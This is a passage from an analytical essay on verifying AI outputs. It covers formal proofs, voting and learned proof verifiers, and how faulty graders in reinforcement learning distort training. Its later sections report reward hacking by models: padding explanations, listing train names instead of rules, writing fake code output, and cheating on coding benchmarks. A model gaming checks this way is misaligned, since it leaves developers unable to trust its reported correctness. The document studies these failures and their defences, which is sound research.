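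Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it will meet a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They want powerful hardware of all kinds to work this way. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would only make a sequence that came with a proof of safety. They expect neural networks to discover useful algorithms and write the code and proofs, but they don't expect to run the networks themselves under such guarantees, because their inner workings seem too messy to verify.

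Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that this is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their claim assumes that people can formally define "safe" and that proofs of safety exist. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that a provably safe general system could run on a feasible amount of computation, or that the proof would still apply after physics was next revised.

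Dalrymple and colleagues try to deal with part of this problem in a programme they call guaranteed safe AI. The specification for a sorting function mentions only its input and output. Whether a robot's next movement is safe also depends on what happens afterwards, so a proof of safety needs a description of the robot's surroundings. The programme has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what the designers are unsure of.
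- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

One of their examples is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaws. The world model describes what inputs the program will receive and what an attacker can do. For medical diagnosis, the same approach would need a model of the human body.

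The guarantee may be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or a proved upper limit on the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow weaker guarantees, such as estimates that become exact only with unlimited computation. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only levels 8 and above as strong. Ordinary testing falls well below level 8, because it covers only the situations testers thought of. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

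Every such guarantee holds only relative to the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and a plan of 1,000 steps, that minimum is about 90%, even if the proof itself is perfect.

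An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and they at least write theirs down. They are right, and written assumptions are easier to criticise, but this doesn't show that anyone can write down enough of them for a household robot, which is another of their examples. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the programme among its research priorities, and notes that guarantees can also be limited to some modules of a system.

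### The price of a proof

For a long time, the most practical objection to requiring proofs was the labour involved. Dalrymple and colleagues conceded in 2024 that strong guarantees took a great deal of highly specialised work, even for simple properties of software. They hoped AI systems would take over most of it.

In mathematics, this has begun to happen. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a rule of thumb from 2005, when Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that it took a week of full-time work to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook guesses that a page of research takes twenty times as long. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would take

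166 × 20 × 40 = 132,800 hours,

or about 66 years of one person's working time. OpenAI's systems verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours.

Cook calls this a fall in cost of four orders of magnitude, but the gain in speed is much clearer than the saving in money. He compares hours of human work with elapsed hours on an unstated number of machines. A reader commenting under his post, without citing a source, put the computing bill at $1 million to $2 million, or about the price of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. If that is right, the saving was about thirteenfold. That figure also depends on Cook's guess of a factor of twenty. Without it, the old rule gives 6,640 hours, and the machines cost more than the mathematicians would have.

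The saving is easier to see for small jobs. Cook has used AI to write formal proofs just to check his work for a blog post, and says he wouldn't have dreamed of paying someone a week's salary to do it. He also expects mission-critical algorithms and security policies to be easier to verify than research mathematics. If he is right, cost is no longer a general reason to do without proofs, though proofs may still be too expensive for some tasks.

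### When no proof arrives

A checker lets users reject wrong answers, but it doesn't supply right ones. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a version of Blocks World that disguises the names of the actions and objects but keeps the logic of the problems the same. Even with feedback from the checker, VAL, the success rate reached only about 10%. Every plan that VAL accepted was valid, but users got no valid plan for the remaining problems, roughly 90% of the total.

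Trying again helps if the model sometimes succeeds. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 10% chance of producing an accepted answer, fifty attempts have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one. If the model can't solve the problem at all, more attempts only use more compute.

Some requests have no formal checker. According to Communications of the ACM, developers have to tune the checking tools to each application, and the design doesn't suit chatbots, which people ask about anything.

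In a flight control system, even a rejected answer can be dangerous. If the program sorting sensor readings fifty times a second proved 96% of its answers, like the best model in the divisor experiment, the controls would be left without a usable reading about twice a second. A system like this needs a fallback. In Dalrymple and colleagues' design for a self-driving car, a backup system takes over if the assumptions in the world model fail, and follows a shorter list of safety rules. The fallback has to be safe without the model's help, so the model is worth adding only for what it does better than the fallback.

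## The case for checking answers without formal proof

Most questions that people ask a language model have no formal checker, but users can still check an answer before relying on it. Software can ask the same question several times and compare the answers, or pass each answer to a second model that looks for mistakes and sends it back for repair. These checks don't prove that an answer is correct, but they might make undetected errors rare enough for many uses. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) take this position on mathematics in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. They give up the guarantee of formal proof so that their method also works on proofs no formal library can yet express, but they still prefer formal proof where it is feasible.

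### Voting

The simplest check is to sample several answers and take the most common one. Suppose each answer has an independent 90% chance of being right. At least three answers out of five are then right with probability

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.991.

Voting on five answers cuts the error rate from 10% to about 0.9% if the errors are independent. But all five answers come from the same model, so their errors may not be independent. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer every time on 3% of questions, perhaps because it has learned a formula incorrectly, and its other errors are independent. If it is right 90% of the time overall, a vote of five leaves an error rate of about 3.3%, and no number of votes can bring it below 3%. The vote on those questions is also unanimous, so it gives users no warning.

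Voting can make a model less accurate. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and a single wrong answer comes up the other 60%, a majority vote over five answers is right only 32% of the time.

Voting raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's contest accuracy only from 77.9% to 86.7%, which shows the effect of shared errors. If the model had been equally likely to answer each question correctly, a vote over many answers would have been right almost every time.

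Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Software can easily check whether two numbers match, but two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would usually fail within the first few thousand moves.

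The researchers used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, for each step. The prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the position it led to, and both went into the next prompt. The software kept sampling until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It discarded replies that were very long or in the wrong format, because the model made more mistakes in them.

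Suppose the right answer has probability p and competes with only one wrong answer. Waiting for a lead of k votes then selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The model's error rate was roughly one in a thousand on replies of normal length. At that rate (p = 0.999) and with a required lead of k = 3, the chance of choosing a wrong move at each step is about one in a billion, so the chance of any mistake in the whole solution is about 0.1%. With k = 2, the system would fail about two times in three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

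The system completed the puzzle without an error, although some individual votes shared errors. When the researchers allowed long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than would be expected if their errors were independent. Discarding those replies removed some of these cases, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

The result depends heavily on the task. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, everything the model needed fitted into a short prompt, and correct answers matched exactly. The method also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps given to each call. They acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the puzzle, and say they were testing whether a model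 could carry out instructions, not whether it could work out what to do. In research mathematics, finding the steps is a large part of the work.

### Learned verifiers and hard questions

A learned verifier can judge answers that software can't compare. How far a user can trust an answer it accepts depends on the verifier's error rates, but also on how often the model was right in the first place. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right with probability p, Bayes' rule gives

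Pr[right | accepted] = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.10(1 − p)).

If the model is right 80% of the time, 1,000 answers include 800 right ones, of which the verifier accepts 760. It also accepts 20 of the 200 wrong ones, so about 97% of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right only 10% of the time, the verifier accepts 95 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so 51% of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right 1% of the time, about 9% of the accepted answers are right.

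The same verifier is therefore very useful on easy questions, but on hard ones, where users most need help, only 51% of the answers it accepts are right. It would have to accept only about 0.1% of wrong answers, instead of 10%, for 99% of accepted answers to be right when the model succeeds 10% of the time. Adding a second verifier with the same error rates would raise the share from 51% to 91% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but two language models may well miss the same errors. The calculation also assumes that the verifier is as accurate on hard questions as on easy ones, and it is probably less accurate on hard ones.

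### Trying again until an answer passes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that generating answers until the verifier accepts one can't make the accepted answer more trustworthy. If the model's chance of success on a question stays the same, an answer accepted on the hundredth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first. If the model can't solve the question, every accepted answer is wrong. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, twenty attempts at such a question have an 88% chance of producing at least one accepted answer.

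They tested this on short programming problems, using the original HumanEval tests as the verifier and the enlarged set of tests to check which of the accepted functions were correct. Weaker models had more false positives among the functions that passed. For some of them, even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

The researchers then gave one point for a correct function and deducted points for a wrong one that passed. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. The models solved most of the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went to harder problems, on which passing functions were more often wrong. With that penalty, returning an accepted answer is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right, which is well above the 51% in the Bayes example.

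Stroebl and colleagues exempted proof checkers, which they treated as having no false positives. They studied only code and didn't test systems that revise an answer after a verifier finds a fault in it. Researchers have since built many such systems, as well as verifiers that accept fewer wrong answers.

### Generating, verifying and revising

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is one of the best-known examples. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, describe it as a research agent for mathematics with three parts, all working in ordinary language. A generator writes a candidate solution, and a verifier gives one of three verdicts:

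- If the solution is correct, the system returns it.
- If it needs minor fixes, a reviser changes it and the verifier checks it again.
- If it has a critical flaw, the generator starts afresh.

Aletheia can also search the web, which helps it avoid citing papers that don't exist. It can report that it has failed to solve a problem, which Luong and Mirrokni say saved researchers time.

Aletheia, which checks and refines its own answers, scored just over 90% on a set of olympiad-level proofs and about 46% on a set of doctoral-level exercises, both graded by human experts. The underlying model alone reached at most about 38% on the exercises, using more computation. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a different loop of checking and refinement solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad, far more than the same models solved without it. The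 paper also reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten research problems in a test called First Proof.

These scores show that the loop helps, but they don't measure how often the verifier accepts a wrong proof. A solution leaves the loop as correct when the verifier accepts it, so it is only as reliable as the verifier's judgement. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), by contrast, describes the system as repeating the cycle until it reaches reliable conclusions.

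The difference matters most on open problems. Google DeepMind tried Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures, and it solved four autonomously. Suppose the verifier from the Bayes example had screened one proof for each problem, and only four of the proofs were right. It would probably have passed all four, along with about 70 wrong ones. Experts would have had about 74 proofs to read instead of 700, but they would still have had to do the final check. Aletheia's own verifier may be much better than the one in this example.

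Some newer agents store intermediate results so that they can work on longer arguments. *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that two of them, Danus and Ansatz, accept these results after review by a language model, without a formal check. If each accepted result had an independent 97% chance of being right, an argument that relied on twenty of them would have only a 54% chance of all twenty being right.

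### How well models judge proofs

A model that can write good proofs may still be bad at judging them. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent error rates in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They want a verifier that rejects as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting very few correct ones, since correct proofs of hard theorems are rare. Their system, OSVerify, uses one model to look for possible errors in the whole proof, then in smaller and smaller parts of it. A second model considers each suspected error several times and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects a proof if it finds one such error. Nie and colleagues found that it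 was easier for a model to judge a specific objection than a whole proof. They trained the second model with reinforcement learning.

The table shows the share of wrong proofs each method accepted when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of correct ones. In the voting method, the model judges the whole proof 16 times.

| Model and method | Putnam contest | Hard2Verify (contest problems) | First Proof (research problems) |
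|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, voting | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OSVerify with training | 10% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, voting | 42% | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 17% | 14% | 40% |

On the Putnam proofs, the trained system had almost the same error rates as the verifier in the Bayes example. On research problems, it still accepted more than a third of the wrong proofs. If one candidate in ten were correct, experts using it would read about 4.6 proofs for each correct one, compared with 7.1 after voting and ten with no verifier. Extra votes eventually stopped helping, so the improvement came from a better way of checking.

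These figures are somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose the rejection thresholds on the same proofs they used for evaluation. But they also deliberately used weak models, to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it was given, and experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions still held after correction. OSVerify also served as the verifier for an agent that proved three open conjectures, and experts accepted those proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares OSVerify to a careful and strict referee. That seems fair for finding errors, but the table gives little reason to rely on its approval of a research proof.

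Barkallah and colleagues try to get some of the advantages of formal proof. In their method, pseudo-formalisation, a model rewrites a proof as short blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. It then checks each block separately, taking the results the block relies on as given. In one example, a proof established that a set couldn't contain both d and −d, then later assumed that all its nonzero elements had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The model found the mistake when the earlier result was stated next to the argument that misused it.

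The method found more errors than asking a model to judge the whole proof, but it missed many. In 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini together missed about 40% of the errors. On 16 proofs from First Proof, a single run with the stronger GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors that referees had reported, compared with 54% from judging the whole proof. Of the method's objections in that run, 77% were valid. These detection rates don't translate directly into false acceptance rates, because a verifier that misses one error in a proof can still reject the proof for another.

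Marking is harder still, because a grader must also decide how much an error matters. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) put errors into 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA olympiad and asked models to mark each solution out of seven. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and larger disagreements counted more. Two human experts scored 0.76 with each other. Against the experts' marks, every model scored below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none scored above 0.53 without them.

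Taking the most common of 16 marks improved agreement only slightly. Even with this vote, three of the four models examined in detail gave marks that were too high, by about 1.3 to 2.3 on average. A system that used such marks to decide which proofs to accept would probably accept too many, although overmarking a proof isn't the same as accepting a wrong one.

### Learning a verifier that accepts no wrong proof

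A verifier in a loop like Aletheia's also affects the solutions it receives, because the reviser changes whatever the verifier flags. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies what a verifier can guarantee in this situation. It begins with a verifier that learns from a random sample of solutions, each labelled as correct or marked at its first wrong step. The PAC bound for learning a function also applies in this case, with H now a finite set of possible verifiers and ε the verifier's error rate.

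That guarantee covers only new solutions from the same distribution as the training sample. If the verifier rejects the fifth step of a solution and the model replaces that step, the new solution may be unlike anything in the sample. The verifier could wrongly accept the new solution even if it had done well on ordinary ones.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, which they call trustable verification. On all but a fraction ε of problems, the verifier must reject every faulty solution, however the model produced it. They show that the same number of training problems is enough if each problem has only a few correct solutions, the learner receives all of them, and the number of possible reasoning steps is finite. The learner can then make its own negative examples by departing from the correct solutions at every possible point. The resulting verifier rejects any solution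 not on the supplied list, even a valid one.

Most mathematical problems have many correct proofs, and the learner may see only one of them, chosen at random. In that case, it can keep every verifier in H that accepts all the training proofs, and accept a new proof only if all the remaining verifiers do. If H contains a perfect verifier, that verifier always remains, so the learner never accepts a wrong proof, though it rejects some correct ones.

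However, the number of examples needed can now grow with |H| instead of ln|H|. For the 1,000-bit programs in the earlier PAC example, |H| is about 10³⁰¹, and no training set could be that large. Some families of verifiers have a structure that makes the task much easier. But the guarantee still assumes that the family contains a perfect verifier, and there is no obvious way to confirm that for a language model reading proofs in ordinary prose.

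## Whether the training feedback measures correctness

Training improves correctness only as far as the grader is right. If the grader approves a wrong answer during training, the update makes the model more likely to give that answer again. The same error by a learned verifier after training lets one wrong answer through.

False positives can teach the model to make errors. False negatives, which are right answers that the grader rejects, mostly slow its learning down.

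### A wrong function that passes its tests

Suppose none of the twenty tests for the sorting function contains a repeated value. A function that sorts the list but drops repeats will pass them all, although it turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Suppose also that a small model writes a correct function 10% of the time, the function that drops repeats 20% of the time, and one that fails the tests 70% of the time.

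To keep the arithmetic short, treat these as the model's only three answers, and give each a score z whose exponential is proportional to its probability. An update in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest changes each score by

Δz = η · p · (r − V),

where p is the answer's probability, r is its reward (1 or 0), V is the current pass rate and η is the step size. The factor p is there because the model produces common answers more often, so they get more of the feedback. With η = 5, the probabilities change as follows.

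| Updates | Correct | Drops repeats | Fails the tests | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 51% | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 16% | 77% | 7% | 93% |
| 3 | 14% | 82% | 4% | 96% |
| 4 | 12% | 85% | 3% | 97% |
| 5 | 11% | 86% | 2% | 98% |

The first update helps because it takes probability away from functions that fail. After that, the model rarely writes failing functions, so each of the two passing functions can gain probability mainly from the other. Both earn the same reward, so the more common one gains more probability. Developers who look only at the reward see the pass rate rise from 30% to 98%, even though the model is correct hardly more often than it was at the start of training.

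If the model had started with 20% correct functions and 10% that drop repeats, those two columns would swap and training would make it 86% correct, even though the grader would make the same mistake.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a general condition for this kind of failure. Let q be the share of passing answers that are wrong. The model is then correct at a rate of V(1 − q). In an idealised form of training with exact, very small steps, the pass rate V never falls, so the reward rises while correctness falls whenever

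V · q′ > (1 − q) · V′,

where the dashes stand for rates of change. The right side is the correctness gained because more answers pass, and the left side is the correctness lost because more of the passing answers are wrong. Between the first and second updates in the table, V rises from 69% to 93%, but q rises from 74% to 83%, and the loss outweighs the gain.

They also work out when q grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average directions in which the model's parameters must move to make correct answers, wrongly accepted answers and rejected answers more likely. Then q grows exactly when

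(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative and grows with q, so wrong answers that pass can speed up their own growth. The first term can be negative if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also teaches the model to prefer correct answers over wrong ones that pass. Anyone who trusts training is in effect relying on this term. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 50% it fell from the beginning, and at 30% it rose and then fell, so a shortcut can win out over the right answer without starting out more common.

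They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had planted the shortcut and taught it to the model beforehand, so the result is weak evidence of how often such failures occur. But the rewards would not have revealed the failure. Moya and colleagues prove that a run in which every accepted answer is right can leave the same training records as a run in which many are wrong, so no monitor can tell the two apart from those records alone.

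### Which grading errors are harmless

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grader errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it happens. Random errors do the least harm. Suppose a grader accepts any wrong answer with probability a and rejects any right one with probability b, whatever the answer contains. Right answers then earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a, so the difference is

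J = 1 − a − b.

GRPO compares answers within a group, so only this difference, J, affects the direction of learning. If a and b are both 20%, J is 0.6, and right answers still get higher rewards on average than wrong ones, though by less than with a perfect grader. If J is 0, the model learns nothing about correctness, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

In one experiment in the review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards on 30% of them.

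When errors are random, it isn't clear that false positives are worse than false negatives. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model trained with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives reached a best test score of 0.896, and one trained with the rates swapped reached 0.878. Each score came from a single run, and the paper warns against concluding from them that one type of error is generally preferable. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's review found false positives slightly more harmful at the same J.

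The two kinds of error have different effects when they depend on what the answer contains, because the model can then learn to avoid or trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers and added chosen faults to an exact grader. In one run, the grader rejected every answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than it would have with a sound grader. The language was irrelevant to the arithmetic, and the model still had to get the sum right to earn its reward.

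False positives let the models earn rewards without calculating the correct total. When the grader accepted any answer close to the true total, it was soon accepting almost everything, and the models stopped improving. Gupta and Joshi also tested graders that accepted any answer containing a certain word. Final accuracy was 85.6% with a sound grader, 64.3% when the word was a polite opening and 0.6% when it was associated with programming. The model could write the polite word and still calculate correctly, but the programming word led it to write imitation code and make up the output. Each reward then strengthened a habit that produced wrong totals.

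The grader's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these results. Egashira and colleagues had the grader accept near misses on only one side of the true total, which halved the accepted range. The grader then made fewer mistakes, but the models ended up worse, probably because the rewards consistently pushed their answers too high or too low.

False negatives also harm training. If a grader rejects every answer in a subject, the model learns nothing about that subject. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting an ordinary answer checker's false negatives raised a model's final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

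### Training against faulty graders

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from faulty graders by running an exact grader alongside each one. The models explained the decisions of access-control programs, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so software can work out exactly which features determined a decision. The exact grader gives a high score to explanations that cite those features and no others.

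A model with 4 billion parameters started with a true score of 0.731. The researchers trained it for 150 steps against each grader, and the exact score affected training only in the control runs. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Grader used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact grader | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules, with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
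| Language model as judge | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Ignores irrelevant features in the explanation | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

In the first training run with the last grader, that grader gave the model 0.940 on new cases, while the model's true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations. One explanation cited eight features when three had decided the case, and any set that includes those three is also enough to decide it. The grader with outdated rules gave many wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations in the right order, and GRPO depends on little more than that order.

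Random misreading did more harm here than one might expect from the studies of flipped rewards. When each of an explanation's ten features has a 15% chance of being misread, about 80% of explanations contain at least one misreading (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80).

Before training, the researchers gave each grader pairs of explanations whose true quality they knew. The grader that checked only decisions preferred the worse explanation 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. The grader that rewarded padding did so 20.8% of the time. This check, together with whether a grader's scores were too high or too low on average, largely predicted how training would fail. The size of the damage was less predictable. In ten further runs with different software and models, training with the grader that rewarded padding always lowered the true score, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22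 in the original experiment. In three of the ten runs, the loss was within two standard errors of zero.

### Errors that many questions share

Some studies find that training amplifies a model's existing shortcuts, while others find that it only preserves them. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) suggests that the result depends on the number of questions for which the same wrong answer is accepted.

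A model uses the same parameters to answer every coding request, so what it learns from one request affects its answers to the others. If only the sorting request's tests lack repeated values, code that drops repeats fails the tests for the other requests, and training on those requests removes the habit. If the tests for most requests lack repeated values, training on those requests reinforces it.

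Li and colleagues tested the idea on a network of about 100,000 parameters that multiplied single digits. With only 64 questions and 100 possible answers, they could compute every probability exactly. The grader always accepted one wrong answer per question, and they varied how many questions shared the same one. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when each question had a different accepted wrong answer. It rose to 16.0% on average when all 64 questions had the same one, though this result varied a lot between runs. When they gave each question its own copy of the network, sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

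They then compared two repairs that removed equally many errors from a grader. One stopped the grader from accepting a wrong answer that had passed on every question, and the other stopped it from accepting wrong answers that had each passed on only one question. After training, the model was 8 percentage points more accurate with the first repair than with the second, or 38 points with larger update steps. Counting the grader's errors would not have revealed this difference. No one has yet run this test on a full-size language model.

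### Shortcuts in released models

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, looked for shortcuts in models that people already use. In each task, the model was given descriptions of some trains, told which were going east, and asked for a rule that explained why, such as that trains with a red car go east. The grader checked only whether the proposed rule gave the right direction for each train, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name without explaining their direction.

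To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked each answer again, since a real rule would still work but a list of the old names would not. On the 250 hardest tasks, 184 of GPT-5 nano's answers passed only the first check, as did 59 from GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting and one from GPT-5. GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, so letting a model think longer can give it more opportunity to find one.

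None of the models trained without RLVR took a shortcut, but neither did two of the three Olmo models trained with it. Helff and colleagues also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Their stronger evidence comes from training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, changing only the grader. With the original grader, the reward began to diverge from the score on renamed trains after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With renaming built into the grader, the gap stayed near zero.

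### Right answers from wrong reasoning

When a grader checks only final answers, training also reinforces flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The model may then use that reasoning again where it leads to a wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question, even reasoning with no merit reaches the right answer about half the time.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* found an advantage for step feedback, which made grading each step look like the natural remedy. An experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues supports this remedy when the steps have an exact grader. Rewarding the right reasons raised the average score for reasons from 0.731 to 0.871. Rewarding only the right decision slightly lowered that score, partly because the model's decisions were almost always right already, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

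Outside such settings, the step grader is usually another trained model, which makes errors too. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained to satisfy such a grader, and rephrasing its answers without changing their logic removed 43% of the gain in reward. In another experiment, using a step grader's score as the reward cut accuracy on school word problems from 71% to 31%. Consulting the step grader only when every answer in a group had failed avoided the problem. Human labels are not a perfect substitute, since about 20% of those in PRM800K, the best-known collection of labelled reasoning steps, are wrong.

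### How accurate real graders are

The best-studied graders of code are the test suites in public benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the task's tests. OpenAI has abandoned the benchmark and explains why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark. Every leading model OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the original human fixes, presumably from its training data. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that wrongly rejects other correct fixes.

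The tests also accept some wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which a program searched for incorrect fixes that would pass the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. It also succeeded on at least 25% of tasks in R2E-Gym, a collection of coding environments for training models, so the problem affects training environments as well as benchmarks.

OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement, and found about 30% of the tasks broken. The Decoder reports that many were too strict, too vague or misleading. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the same share of the public tasks is broken, about 512 are sound, so at least about 75 of the best model's 587 passes were on broken tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models,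 had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Cheating can make it unclear what score a model should get. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, gave a range for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the evaluators exclude the tasks on which it cheated.

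### Audits, hidden tests and better graders

Defenders of training can accept all this and reply that developers can find and fix a grader's errors. Moya and colleagues show how random audits could help. A more reliable check labels some of the accepted answers as right or wrong. The training update then lowers the probability of the wrong ones, omitting any part of that change that would affect how fast the pass rate rises. In their theory, the probability taken from wrong answers therefore goes to correct ones. In the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised correctness from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter raised it to 95.2%.

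This is a large effect, but a quarter of the passing answers is a lot to audit. If half of the 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had passed, a quarter of those would be about 660,000. People couldn't check that many closely, though a slower and more thorough program might. Egashira and colleagues tried something similar, replacing their faulty grader with an exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact grader on one step in ten was enough to rescue most runs that had stopped improving, but preventing a collapse required it on every second step.

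Hiding tests stops a model from writing code to fit them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns that a grader running only visible tests can reward code that doesn't do its job. But if the hidden tests also lack repeated values, the function that drops repeats still earns its reward. Developers can detect this problem by keeping some tests out of training altogether and checking for a gap between the training reward and the score on those tests. Gupta and Joshi describe one such comparison, which favours the defenders. Weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on held-out tests hardly changed, and over 800 steps the model didn't produce more wrong programs that passed the weak tests.

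Improving a grader also works when someone knows which faults to fix, as the renamed trains show. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* proposes searching a grader for such faults before training starts. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which researchers found phrases that fooled a language model acting as a judge, then retrained it to reject them. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found phrases that made the retrained judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers.

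Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against learnable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. These defences also need a more reliable check than the grader, at least for a sample of answers. A much larger set of tests or a formal proof could provide this for the sorting function, but legal advice would need experts, who sometimes disagree.

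## Whether low error carries over to new, hostile and long tasks

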